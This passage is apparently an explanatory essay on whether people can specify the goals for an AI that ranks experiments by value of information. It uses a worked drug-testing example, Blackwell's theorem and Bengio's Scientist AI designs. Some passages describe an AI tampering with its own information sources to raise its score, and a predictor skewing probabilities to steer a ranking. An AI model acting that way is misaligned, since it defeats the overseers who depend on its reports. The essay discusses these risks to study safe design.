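# Can people specify the goals for an AI that ranks experiments by value of information?

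## What must be known before experiments can be ranked by value of information?

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the person making it learns something first. Statisticians worked out how to calculate it around 1960. Experiments can be ranked by how much their results would improve a later decision, minus what the experiments cost. An AI system could rank far more experiments than a committee has time to read about. But some of the numbers in the calculation describe what somebody wants, and people disagree about where an AI would get them.

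Suppose a hospital must decide whether to replace an old drug with a new one, and can test the new drug first. The hospital is the *principal*, the person or organization that the ranking is for and that is responsible for the later decision. The *downstream decision* is whether to switch drugs. The *ranker* is the AI system that orders the candidate tests but does not choose or run them. The *specification* is the hospital's statement of what it could do, how good each outcome would be, what the tests cost, and which tests are not allowed.

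One answer is that people write the whole specification and the ranker only computes. The field's founding text, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961), assumes that the decision maker "can specify" the actions, experiments, probabilities and utilities. A utility is a number representing how good an outcome is for the principal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues for keeping the AI's part separate by training the predictor without any preferences and bringing them in only when someone decides. Building preferences into training narrows the range of beliefs the predictor can report, and a decision maker can gain from this only if digesting the fuller report takes effort. In practice it often does, which weakens the case for separation.

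Others doubt that people can write such a specification, and would have the AI infer what they want from their choices, texts or other behaviour. One technical reason for doubt is that a rational agent can have a loss function (utility with the sign reversed) without being able to write it down. *Action-BED* (2026), a machine-learning paper on choosing experiments to inform later actions, takes its loss function from the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which imply that every rational agent has one.

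The remaining answer is that the AI ends up constructing goals. If neither the specification nor anything people have done settles some point, the AI still has to rank the experiments, so something inside it determines what matters. The hardest part of the dispute is whether this would make the ranker *goal-directed*, meaning disposed to favour some outcomes in the world over others and to select its outputs accordingly.

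Unlike a goal-directed ranker, a *non-agentic* one answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing goals in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a design, called Scientist AI. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. In research, it would propose experiments likely to reduce uncertainty about the theories, and humans would carry them out. They argue that designing good experiments does not require human-like agency. They acknowledge that even a pure question-answerer affects the world, because users act on its answers, and that it could choose among answers when several are equally correct. They propose ensuring that every question has exactly one valid answer. For a ranker, that requires a specification complete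 enough to determine a single order.

### The net-value formula

Raiffa and Schlaifer picture the problem as a game with four moves. The decision maker chooses an experiment, chance produces a result, the decision maker chooses an action, and chance then discloses the true state of the world. To find the best first move, one works backwards from the end: for each possible result, find the best action; then average over the results to see what the experiment was worth. For an experiment $e$, the calculation comes to

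$$\text{net value}(e) = \mathbb{E}_{y \mid e}\Big[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\theta) \mid y\big]\Big] - \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\theta)\big] - c(e)$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown state of the world, $a$ is an action, $u(a,\theta)$ is the utility of taking that action in that state, $y$ is a result of experiment $e$, and $c(e)$ is the experiment's cost. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by probability.

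The middle term is the highest expected utility the principal can get without an experiment, choosing on its present beliefs. The action that achieves it is the *Bayes act*. In the first term, the principal sees a result $y$, revises its beliefs, and then takes the best action, which may be a different one. Nobody knows beforehand which result will come, so the term averages over all possible results, weighted by their probability. The value of information is the first term minus the middle one. Subtracting the cost leaves the net value, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) treated the same kind of quantity as a price, the most that a decision maker should pay to learn the answer before choosing.

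Before costs, the value of an experiment is therefore never negative, because the principal can always ignore the result. The value is zero when no possible result would change the principal's action, even if a scientist would find the result interesting. Both properties assume that the principal takes the Bayes act after the experiment, which real users of information often fail to do.

Three later papers use the same structure, and none treats value as a property of the experiment alone. *Action-BED* defines the best way to gather data as the one with the lowest expected future loss, assuming later actions are optimal. This expected loss is the first term of the formula with the sign reversed. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026), on choosing which data points to label, also evaluates each choice by a stated loss, and traces the approach to Raiffa and Schlaifer and to the statistician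 Dennis Lindley. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures the value of an AI's advice to a person in the same way. That value depends on both the loss function and how closely the advice tracks the truth.

One can subtract the cost of the experiment, $c(e)$, at the end only if that cost and the consequences of the action share a unit, and the principal's utility is roughly linear in that unit over the range at stake. The unit need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director who counts cures. The benefit of a new drug is the number of patients cured later, and the main cost of a trial is its effect on the number cured among the patients enrolled. The linearity condition would fail for a clinic that one expensive trial could push towards bankruptcy. That clinic would have to assign a utility to each whole sequence of experiment, result,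 action and state, with no separate cost term, which would mean specifying many more values.

### One drug, two tests

Suppose the new drug is effective with probability 0.5 and, independently, has a serious side effect with probability 0.3. Adopting it is worth +100 if it is effective and −50 if it is not. The side effect, if present, lowers either value by $w$. Keeping the old drug is worth 0. Test E would reveal whether the new drug is effective, and test S would reveal whether it has the side effect. Both tests are perfectly accurate and, for the moment, free.

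Let $w$ be 60. Adopting the drug now has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 − 0.3 × 60 = 7. This is greater than 0, so without a test the hospital adopts the drug.

If test E shows that the drug works, adopting it is worth 100 − 18 = 82 on average, where 18 is the expected harm from a possible side effect. If the test shows that the drug does not work, adopting it would be worth −68, so the hospital keeps the old drug, which is worth 0. The average is 0.5 × 82 = 41. Adopting the drug without a test is worth 7 on average, so the value of test E is 41 − 7 = 34. If test S gives a clean result (probability 0.7), adopting is worth 25. If it gives a bad result, adopting is worth 25 − 60 = −35, and the hospital keeps the old drug. The average is 0.7 × 25 = 17.5, so the value of test S is 17.5 − 7 = 10.5, much less than that of test E.

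Now suppose $w$ is 300 and nothing else changes. Adopting at once is worth 25 − 90 = −65, so the hospital would keep the old drug, for a baseline of 0. A good result on test E raises the value of adopting only to 100 − 90 = 10, so the test is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. After a clean result on test S, adopting is still worth 25, so that test is worth 17.5 and now ranks first.

The facts about the drug are the same in both cases. Two hospitals could agree on every probability and still need to rank the experiments in opposite orders, without either being mistaken.

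A ranking by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about chosen unknowns, would not reflect the difference. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) defines information gain as the entropy of beliefs before the experiment minus the expected entropy afterwards, where entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. Test E yields 1 bit and test S about 0.88 bits, whatever $w$ is, so test E comes first both times.

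Real tests make errors, which makes the sensitivity to $w$ worse. Suppose that test E gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not the drug works. A good result then raises the probability of efficacy from 0.5 to 0.9. The test keeps most of its value if $w$ is 60 but loses all of it if $w$ is 300, because the hospital would then adopt the drug only if that probability exceeded about 0.93.

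| Experiment | Information gain | Value if $w$ = 60 | Value if $w$ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test E | 1 bit | 34 | 5 |
| Test S | 0.88 bits | 10.5 | 17.5 |
| Test E with one error in ten | 0.53 bits | 26.5 | 0 |
| Tests E and S together | 1.88 bits | 34 | 35 |

The hospital does not have to put an exact figure on $w$. With free and accurate tests, test E stays ahead until $w$ reaches about 217, so the ranker needs to know only whether $w$ is above or below that. One question can settle this: would the hospital adopt a drug that certainly works but has a 46 per cent chance of the side effect? Adopting it would be worth 100 − 0.46$w$, which is positive only while $w$ is below about 217. The ranker should therefore put test E first if the answer is yes and test S first if it is no. This is probably the best reason for optimism about the first answer, that people can specify what the ranker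 needs. That optimism has limits, because the question relies on the example having a single unknown preference and on the person answering being able to make sense of a 46 per cent chance of serious harm.

Costs can reverse the order too. If $w$ stays at 60, test E costs 30 and test S costs 5, the net values are 4 and 5.5, so test S ranks first. If the decision then affects twice as many patients, every payoff doubles but the tests cost the same, so the net values become 38 and 16 and test E ranks first again. A hospital can look up or forecast the number of patients, but someone has to decide whether to count only the hospital's own patients or everyone whose doctors will copy its choice.

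The value of running both tests, shown in the bottom row of the table, cannot be worked out from the tests' separate values. With $w$ at 60, running both is worth no more than running test E alone, since the hospital would adopt an effective drug even with the side effect. With $w$ at 300, the pair is worth 35, while the two separate values add up to only 22.5. If $w$ is still 300, each test costs 20 and the hospital has time for only one, neither is worth running, since test E nets −15 and test S nets −2.5. If it has time for two and may stop after the first, it should begin with test E and run test S only if the drug proves effective, for a net value of 5. Beginning with test S yields 1. The best order therefore depends on how many tests the hospital has time for, even when utilities and costs stay the same. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*,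 a 2026 tutorial, makes this choice explicit by defining utility over a set number of further experiments, which someone has to choose.

### Which inputs are facts?

Probabilities are the clearest example of something an AI could supply. They are judgements, but evidence can correct them, and Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that when there is a long record of frequencies, any two reasonable people would assign nearly the same probabilities. An AI can estimate from trial data that a side effect has a 0.3 chance of occurring without judging how bad the side effect is.

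No trial of the drug could supply $w$ in the same way. A hospital that learns how patients live with the side effect may well change its mind about $w$, but after all the evidence is in, someone still has to weigh that harm against a cure. Raiffa and Schlaifer have the clinic director imagine that he knows the new drug's true cure rate and ask himself how far it must exceed the old drug's before he would accept the side effects. His answer puts side effects and cures on one scale. They use the same method for a serious administrative annoyance in a factory, where the manager names the sum he would pay to avoid it. In both cases, a person makes the trade-off before the calculation is done. Huan and colleagues likewise describe the utility function as chosen to reflect the purpose of the experiment, which leaves open who chooses it.

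The list of actions is partly a matter of fact, since law, supply and budget determine what a hospital can do. But someone must also choose which actions to consider. In the preface to the theory's founding text, Raiffa and Schlaifer say that the analysis of any decision begins with a "purely intuitive selection" of the courses of action worth considering, and they call the search for the best of all possible actions hopeless. Formal methods apply only after this selection has been made. In the drug example, a third option, such as adopting the drug only for patients who have failed on the old one, would change the value of both tests, but the formula provides no way to find it.

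The formula does not include constraints. A constraint rules out an experiment however valuable its result would be, so it has to be applied to the list of candidates before the ranking begins. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar design. Information gain alone does not account for whether an experiment is dangerous or unethical, so they add a separate check that predicts the probability of harm and blocks a proposal if that probability exceeds a threshold based on how much risk people will tolerate.

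The formula also assumes that the principal acts on the result, and does so optimally. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) keeps the experimenter's own loss function but adds another input, beliefs about who will act and by what rule. These beliefs are forecasts of behaviour, which a ranker could in principle learn from data.

| Input | In the drug example | Fact or preference |
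|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.5 for efficacy, 0.3 for the side effect, independence | Fact, in the sense that evidence can correct the estimate |
| Candidate experiments | Tests E and S | Fact as to what is feasible; preference as to what the principal wants considered |
| Actions | Adopt the new drug or keep the old one | Fact as to what is open; preference, or intuition, as to the shortlist |
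| Utilities | +100, −50, 0 and $w$ | Preference |
| Costs | Zero at first, then 30 and 5, then 20 each | Fact in money, staff time or patients; preference in the conversion to utility |
| Constraints | None; a ban on testing in children would be one | Preference of the principal, or a rule that others impose on it |
| Time horizon | One test before deciding, or two | Fact where there is an outside deadline; otherwise preference |
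| Who will act | The hospital, taking the Bayes act | Fact, as a forecast of behaviour |

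## Can experiments be ranked without anyone's goals?

The two hospitals in the drug example agree on every probability but still need opposite rankings. On some comparisons, though, no two hospitals could disagree. Any hospital would find test E at least as valuable as the version that makes one error in ten, no matter how it weighs the side effect. A ranker could make these comparisons without knowing anyone's goals. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly which comparisons these are, and in 1953 he generalized the result.

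### Comparisons on which every principal agrees

Blackwell's theorem treats an experiment as a list of probabilities: how likely each result is in each possible state of the world. One experiment is at least as good as another for every prior (the beliefs held beforehand) and every utility exactly when somebody holding only the first experiment's result could simulate the second by adding noise. In symbols, the condition is

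$$P_2(z \mid \theta) = \sum_{y} G(z \mid y)\, P_1(y \mid \theta)$$

Here $P_1(y \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the first experiment gives result $y$ when the state is $\theta$, and $P_2(z \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the second gives result $z$ in that state. $G$ is the noise, a rule that replaces each $y$ with some $z$ at fixed probabilities. $G$ cannot depend on $\theta$, because the person adding the noise does not know the state. For instance, flipping the result of the accurate test E one time in ten turns it into the error-prone one.

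Half of the theorem is easy to see. Someone who has run the better experiment can add the noise to its result and then act as they would have on the worse one, so the better experiment cannot be worth less to them. The other half is that if no noise rule turns the first experiment into the second, then the second is worth more for some prior and some utility. The proof looks at the behaviour that each experiment makes possible, meaning the probability of each action in each state. The patterns of behaviour that the first experiment allows form a convex set. If the second experiment allows a pattern outside that set, a plane separates that pattern from the set, and the plane's coefficients, read as prior times utility, describe a decision maker who would prefer the second experiment.

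Tests E and S fail the condition in both directions. If two drugs both have the side effect but only one works, test S gives the same result for both, so adding noise to that result cannot reproduce test E, which tells them apart. Likewise, test E gives the same result for two drugs that both work but differ in the side effect, so adding noise to its result cannot reproduce test S. By the theorem, some principals would therefore put E first and others S, as the hospitals with $w$ at 60 and at 300 do.

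Even two tests of the same thing can fail to be comparable. Suppose that a lenient test of efficacy passes every effective drug but also passes 20 per cent of ineffective ones, while a strict test fails every ineffective drug but also fails 20 per cent of effective ones. Anyone trying to imitate the strict test from the lenient one's results would have to turn every pass into a fail, since any pass might come from an ineffective drug, and would then fail the effective drugs too. The reverse imitation breaks down in the same way. With the payoffs of the drug example, the order depends on $w$ again:

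| Test of efficacy | Value if $w$ = 60 | Value if $w$ = 300 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 27.2 | 0 | 0.61 bits |
| Strict | 25.8 | 4 | 0.61 bits |

The hospital that fears the side effect less can tolerate a few bad drugs getting through. The other hospital gains so little from an effective drug that it would not use one just because it passed the lenient test. The two tests have exactly the same information gain.

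Candidate experiments usually test different things, so most pairs are like E and S. The clearest exceptions are pairs in which one experiment contains the other. Running both tests beats running either alone, and a trial with 200 patients beats one of the same design with 100, because the hospital could ignore half the data. But the better experiment in such a pair usually costs more, and the theorem doesn't account for cost, so someone still has to decide how much the second hundred patients are worth. The guarantee also assumes that the principal takes the Bayes act, since extra information can hurt someone who uses it badly.

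A ranker with no access to anyone's goals can therefore do one useful thing, which is to remove any candidate that another could simulate without requiring more money, time or risk. In the drug example, suppose every test requires some money, time or risk. The ranker can then remove the error-prone version of test E, provided the accurate version requires no more of any of the three. Tests E and S stay on the list, together with the option of running both, and the ranker has no basis for ordering these three options.

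### What a ranking by entropy assumes

Information gain gives a complete order of experiments, apart from ties, but it is also a value of information, calculated for a principal with a particular decision to make. It looks neutral because a ranker can compute it without consulting the hospital.

Suppose that the principal's only decision is to publish a probability for each possible state, and that its utility is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the state that turns out to be true. If it believes $p$ and publishes $q$, its expected utility is $\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 q(\theta)$. That sum is highest when $q$ equals $p$, so the Bayes act is to publish what it believes:

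$$\max_{q} \sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 q(\theta) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta) = -H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of its beliefs. Put into the net-value formula, this makes the value of an experiment equal to the entropy beforehand minus the expected entropy afterwards, which is the information gain. Before test E, the principal publishes 50 per cent for efficacy and scores −1 whichever way the truth falls. After the test it publishes certainty and scores 0, so the test is worth 1 bit. A gambler who can bet on every unknown at fair odds, and whose utility is the logarithm of his wealth, would rank experiments in the same order.

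The hospital resembles neither of them, since a sharper probability is useful to it only if it changes which drug it uses.

Other measures of uncertainty correspond to other decisions. Suppose the right dose of a drug is one, two, three or four tablets, all equally likely. One test would show whether the number is odd or even, and another whether it is low (one or two) or high (three or four). Each test rules out half the possibilities, so each yields 1 bit. But variance is the right measure of uncertainty for someone who must name a dose and whose loss is the square of the error. The variance starts at 1.25 and falls to 1 after the odd-or-even test or 0.25 after the low-or-high test, so the low-or-high test is far better. Anyone who picks entropy over variance here has decided that mistaking one tablet for four is no worse than mistaking one for two.

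Somebody must also choose which unknowns to count. Suppose that, when the side effect is present, test S would also show which of two equally likely genes causes it. If the list of unknowns includes the gene, test S yields 0.88 + 0.3 = 1.18 bits and moves ahead of test E, even though knowing the gene would not change what either hospital does.

Thomas Loredo, an astronomer at Cornell University, has defended information gain for cases where no particular action is in view. His *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes a cycle of observing, inferring and designing the next observation. He accepts that the design stage is a decision problem and needs a utility function. He writes that the costs and benefits of decisions are obvious in econometrics or biometrics, but physical scientists usually only report what the data imply for various hypotheses. They therefore need a utility function that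 measures how much an experiment improves those inferences. Loredo adopts Dennis Lindley's 1956 proposal to compare experiments by the information they are expected to provide.

When the measurement noise does not depend on what is being measured, the most informative observation under this utility is the one whose outcome is hardest to predict. Loredo applied the rule to simulated data on a planet orbiting another star, using each round of results to pick the time of the next observation, and found that it could make observing much more efficient.

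The defence is a good one for the astronomer, because people he has never met will use his estimate of the orbit for purposes he cannot foresee, and a score that rewards accuracy everywhere is a reasonable stand-in for all those purposes. Using that score is still a choice made on their behalf, and Loredo's framework requires other choices too. The scientist divides the parameters into interesting ones and "nuisance" ones, and averages over the latter. If observations differ in cost, Loredo would subtract the cost from the utility, so someone must decide how many bits an hour of telescope time is worth. Loredo's other simulated problem, finding a hidden object, is motivated by the search for buried landmines. There the results would clearly guide an action, and missing a mine is much worse than digging up a tin can.

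### Who chooses the experiments for Scientist AI?

The designers of Scientist AI set out to build a system with no goals. Since 2023, they have given different accounts of what such a system could do about experiments.

In May of that year, Bengio's *AI Scientists* proposed AI systems modelled on ideal scientists, which would explain observations without acting in the world on their own. In the first published version, people would ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers. They could ask the AI to suggest experiments, but seeking knowledge would not be an explicit goal of the AI. Bengio did not say what standard the AI would use to choose its suggestions. A request for a useful experiment on a cancer drug has thousands of possible answers, so an AI that suggests three must use some standard to choose them.

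Bengio later revised the essay and removed the request for experiments. His model is now the "non-experimental" scientist, a pure physicist who reads about other people's experiments and never does any. His AI Scientist only generates theories. A second network, the AI Agent, learns from it to answer questions, and can plan towards a goal if the question contains one. Bengio considers the theory generator the safest kind of AI because it has no goal and does not plan. A hospital using only the theory generator would have to think of tests E and S itself.

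In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed judging experiments by information gain, meaning how much the results would help decide between competing theories. Because nobody could list every possible experiment, they would train a neural network to generate candidates. It would use a method called GFlowNet, which draws candidates at random but favours those with a high score, in this case information gain.

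Calculating that score exactly for every candidate experiment would take too long, so they would train a second network to estimate it from invented data. They would draw an experiment, then a relevant theory from those the Scientist AI considers plausible, and then a result the experiment might give if the theory were true. The Scientist AI supplies the probabilities needed to calculate how informative that result would be, and the second network learns to predict this from the experiment's description alone. Its estimates then serve as the scores for training the generator. A filter removes dangerous or unethical proposals, and people run or simulate the remaining experiments.

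Here the designers have supplied the goal, which is to distinguish between theories. People still decide which field of science the system covers, which matters because the authors expect narrow systems to be enough for most research. They also set the tolerance for risk and choose experiments, but only from those the generator proposes. An experiment that would settle a hospital's decision but teach scientists little would appear less often than a more informative one, and might never appear if the space of experiments is large enough. The filter does not correct this, because it checks whether running an experiment would do harm and gives no extra weight to test S when the hospital is afraid of the side effect.

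Bengio and colleagues also see a danger in the score itself. An AI designing experiments to reduce uncertainty might try to tamper with its sources of information. They would guard against this by excluding such tampering from the experiments it may consider and by having it treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about. So even a score that includes no outcome for patients or hospitals needs protection once a system searches for ways to raise it.

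The latest of these texts, *The Scientist AI* (March 2026), comes from LawZero, the organization building the system. In it, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, including Bengio, consider two theories that fit all past observations equally well. The system, they write, "rests in that ambiguity" and averages over both theories. It does not look for an experiment to separate them, and it has "no channel through which a user could instill" a drive to do so.

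This follows from what they count as a preference between outcomes. On their account, a classifier trained in the ordinary way, by log likelihood, has no such preference, but one that gives double weight to errors on one class does. Log likelihood is the logarithmic score under which information gain is a value of information, and it treats all possible truths alike. A hospital's $w$ is closer to the double weight, since it treats some mistakes as worse than others. Even with the logarithmic score, a system that sought out experiments would prefer a world in which people run them to one in which they do not.

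Fornasiere and colleagues do not think human science should be like this. They write that human interests rightly shape the questions scientists ask, and that they are not yet sure AI can handle that responsibility.

| Text | Who proposes experiments | Standard | Who decides what to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's essay as first published, May 2023 | The AI, if people ask | Not stated | People |
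| Bengio, revised essay | People, if they use only the theory generator | People's own | People |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2025 | A trained generator | Information gain over theories, after a filter for harm | People |
| Fornasiere and colleagues, March 2026 | People | People's own | People |

It is unclear how much the 2026 version rules out. A system without a drive to experiment could still answer questions about experiments. The hospital could ask it how likely the drug is to work and how often test E would be wrong, then combine the answers with its own utilities in a spreadsheet to compute the ranking. People could also keep the 2025 generator as a separate tool that they build and switch on when they want proposals, though the overview describes no such tool. In both cases, the goals come from outside the system.

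In their overview, Fornasiere and colleagues propose that a public version stop users from asking about the behaviour of agents, because someone could otherwise ask what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. This restriction could also stop a hospital from asking whether doctors would change their prescriptions after a trial, and the value of the trial depends on the answer. The hospital would need a version without the restriction or a forecast from another source.

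### Do systems that choose their own data learn more?

Leaving the choice of experiments to people may have drawbacks, and the dispute about this predates Scientist AI. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recounts that in 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI would by default take the form of a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. By this definition a ranker is a tool, because it only displays an order of experiments.

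The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools in two ways. First, they are worth more to users, who want results rather than advice, and they do not have to wait for a person to approve each step. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. Gwern's second claim, which bears more directly on experiments, is that agents will learn better, because a system that chooses its own data can target the gaps in what it has learned.

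Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. In one textbook problem, a learner that labels examples at random needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$, while one that chooses its examples needs a number proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For example, precisely finding the lowest effective dose among a thousand settings could take on the order of a thousand random tests, but a learner that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs about ten.

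Gwern also gives less artificial cases. Clinical trials that check their data as they go can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Allocating measurements well can improve on an even split by 50 per cent or more. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and reached positions that the human games did not contain. Gwern argues that human records have gaps of this kind everywhere, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so leave no data about them.

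Gwern also argues from logic that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose not to act and so can do anything a tool can do. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. He also concedes that agents are harder to build, that training them can take much more computation, and that they may need more data in some respects and less in others.

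*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, applies the objection directly to Scientist AI. Its author expects laboratories that let their systems explore to stay ahead of Bengio's team. The author also argues that observations alone cannot show whether one thing causes another, or the reverse, or whether something else causes both. To tell these apart, a system must either act or make assumptions about causes. A commenter replied that workable assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before their effects and that people mostly use causal language correctly. The author answered that an AI relying on these would only be indexing what people already know.

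The point about causes is much weaker once people run experiments and give the AI the results. A randomized trial gives the same evidence about what a drug does no matter who ordered the trial. Most of Gwern's evidence about learning is limited in the same way, because it concerns which data to collect, and a person can collect them. The search for the lowest effective dose still takes about ten tests if a nurse runs each one on the ranker's advice. This supports the February 2025 design, in which the system proposes experiments and people perform them. It is less favorable to the March 2026 version, unless people are good at working out for themselves which experiment would be most informative.

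Involving people slows the process down, and how much depends on the experiment. A committee that takes a week to approve a year-long drug trial lengthens the process by about 2 per cent. AlphaGo's self-play would have been impossible if someone had needed to approve each game, but the games were harmless and didn't need approval. The difficult cases are probably laboratories where robots can run hundreds of chemical tests a day, a few of which could be dangerous.

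Keeping people in the process also guarantees less than the last column of the table suggests. Gwern observes that the more users trust a tool, the less they check its answers. He gives the example of "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. As the programs improved, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the games. If a hospital always runs the top-ranked test, then whoever chose the ranking standard has decided which tests it runs.

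Another reply to Gwern is that the most capable language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a huge, fixed body of text, which no system had to go out and gather. In a later essay, *guardian angel*, Gwern still counts passive data collection among the reasons chatbots have disappointed in professional and creative work. The reply is weak for ranking experiments anyway, because an experiment is worth considering mainly when the existing data do not contain the answer.

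Bengio has since moved towards agents. In the spring of 2026 he gave an interview to the podcast 80,000 Hours. According to Wiblin's (2026) introduction to it, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio now believes that developers can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be that solid in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter because the leading systems are advancing so quickly.

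If Gwern is right that systems should choose their own data, they will need a standard to choose by, and his examples show that the best choice depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. He notes that splitting patients evenly is ideal for someone who wants equally precise estimates of every treatment, if all the treatments are equally variable. An adaptive trial designed to find the best of five drugs soon stops giving patients the weak ones. It identifies the best drug faster but leaves only rough estimates of how bad the others are, and a hospital that already uses one of the others may have wanted a more precise estimate of it.

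## How does the ranking work when people state the decision in full?

A hospital that knows what it wants can set the standard for ranking experiments itself and leave none of that choice to the AI. The hospital writes the whole specification, an AI predictor supplies only probabilities, and a fixed program combines the two into a ranking. People then look at the ranking and choose an experiment. This section assumes that the hospital can put numbers on everything it cares about, though that may not be true.

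### Four steps and what an auditor can check

The hospital first writes a specification that gives a utility for every combination of action and outcome, a cost for every test in the same unit, and a list of tests it will not allow. An auditor can check that no combination is missing and that somebody with authority signed the document before seeing a ranking, since that person could otherwise adjust the utilities until a favourite test came first. The auditor can also work out what the numbers imply and ask whether the hospital agrees. In the drug example, setting the side effect at 60 commits the hospital to adopting a drug that certainly works and certainly has the side effect, so 60 is too low if the doctors would refuse that drug.

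The predictor, which comes second, estimates how likely each state of the world is and how likely each test result would be in each state. An auditor can collect all the occasions on which it gave a result a 30 per cent chance and check whether the result came up about 30 per cent of the time. The auditor can also check that the revised probabilities, averaged over the possible results, equal the starting probability. The predictor doesn't need to use the utilities, so its estimates should stay exactly the same if the hospital changes its utilities. The first check is the hardest because it needs a record of similar tests, which a new kind of experiment doesn't have.

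*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* explains why building the hospital's priorities into the predictor's training causes problems. Giving more weight to the outcomes that matter most shifts the predictor's probabilities towards them, as intended, but it also distorts the forecasts of what data an experiment will produce. The program would then plan for results that are less likely than forecast. The paper's method leaves the predictor unchanged and applies the weights in the later calculation.

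The third step is arithmetic, and software for it already keeps the parts separate. *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit in which one module holds the probability model and the permitted experiments and another holds the utility, so a user can replace the utility without changing the model. An auditor can run such a program on small cases with known answers and check that doubling every utility and every cost leaves the order unchanged. Whoever writes the program still makes choices that affect the result. When Kerrigan and colleagues compared current methods under the same conditions, none was best on every task, and an older method improved substantially once its network was given information about how far the experiment had progressed. These choices affect how close a program gets to the best plan, but the utility still determines which plan is best.

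In the last step, people see the ranking together with its inputs. A useful display would show which action each result would lead to, and how much a utility would have to change before two tests swapped ranks. People then choose a test, and an auditor can compare their choices with the ranking. If people repeatedly reject the top test for the same reason, the specification is probably missing a cost or a constraint.

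A predictor that doesn't set the utilities could still influence the ranking by skewing its probabilities. Separating probabilities from utilities does not prevent this, but it narrows what an auditor has to check, since the auditor knows which numbers came from the predictor and can compare them with what happened.

### Why the arithmetic is expensive

For the two drug tests, a spreadsheet can do the third step. When a test has many possible results, the program has to simulate them. It draws a possible result, revises the beliefs, and averages the utility of each action over many possible states. It then keeps the action with the highest average and starts again with another result. It repeats this for every candidate experiment.

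Planning several experiments ahead multiplies the work. With ten candidate tests, two possible results for each, and time to run three, there are 5,760 sequences of tests and results. With a hundred candidates, there are about 7.8 million.

With fewer simulations, the program overestimates the test's value on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 whatever the test shows, but the program's estimate for each is typically off by 1 in either direction. The program keeps the higher of the two estimates, which averages about 0.56. A test that gives the hospital no information therefore appears to have some value.

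Ranking by information gain has the same problem, because entropy also has to be calculated separately for each simulated result. Huan and colleagues point out that researchers throughout the field assume extensive calculation is worthwhile for planning better experiments, often because calculating takes far fewer resources than experimenting. This assumption plainly holds for a year-long drug trial, but it may not hold for a laboratory robot that could run a test in less time than the program needs to evaluate it.

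Four recent algorithms reduce the computation in different ways. All four need someone to state a loss or a utility first, and they assume that whoever acts on the data will take the Bayes act. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* drops the assumption about the Bayes act.

### Training a network to plan and decide

The earliest of the four comes from *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (Huang, Acerbi and colleagues, 2024). The paper's *decision utility gain* is how much a particular result changes the expected utility of the best decision. It can be negative, since a bad result lowers the utility the hospital can expect, but its average over the possible results is the value of information.

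To avoid recalculating this average before every experiment, they train a neural network with two outputs on simulated experiments. One output proposes the next experiment, and the other predicts outcomes so that the system can pick a decision at the end. During training, they reward the first output whenever the utility of the best available decision rises, even if the rise comes several experiments later. Training takes a lot of simulated data, but afterwards the network proposes experiments almost instantly.

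In one test, a system must choose among four treatments for a new patient and can first query the records of past patients, all of them simulated. The utility is 1 for the right treatment and 0 for a wrong one. Over 100 new patients, the network chose correctly more often than five other methods, including two that seek information gain aimed at the decision or at the new patient. In another test, the system had 50 trials to find three good settings for a machine-learning model. The network again performed best, most clearly in the first ten trials.

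The researchers had to supply the utility, the possible decisions, the number of experiments and a source of training data. They warn that performance could suffer if the utility changes after training. A hospital that changed its mind about how much the side effect matters might therefore have to retrain the network, whereas with a separate calculator, it would only have to change one number. The two outputs share most of the network, so training for the hospital's utility can affect the predictions.

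*Action-BED* also trains for a stated loss, but it gets rid of one layer of the calculation. Choosing the best action separately for each result amounts to choosing the best rule for turning results into actions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,\theta)\mid y\big]\Big] = \min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,y}\big[\ell(\pi(y),\theta)\big]$$

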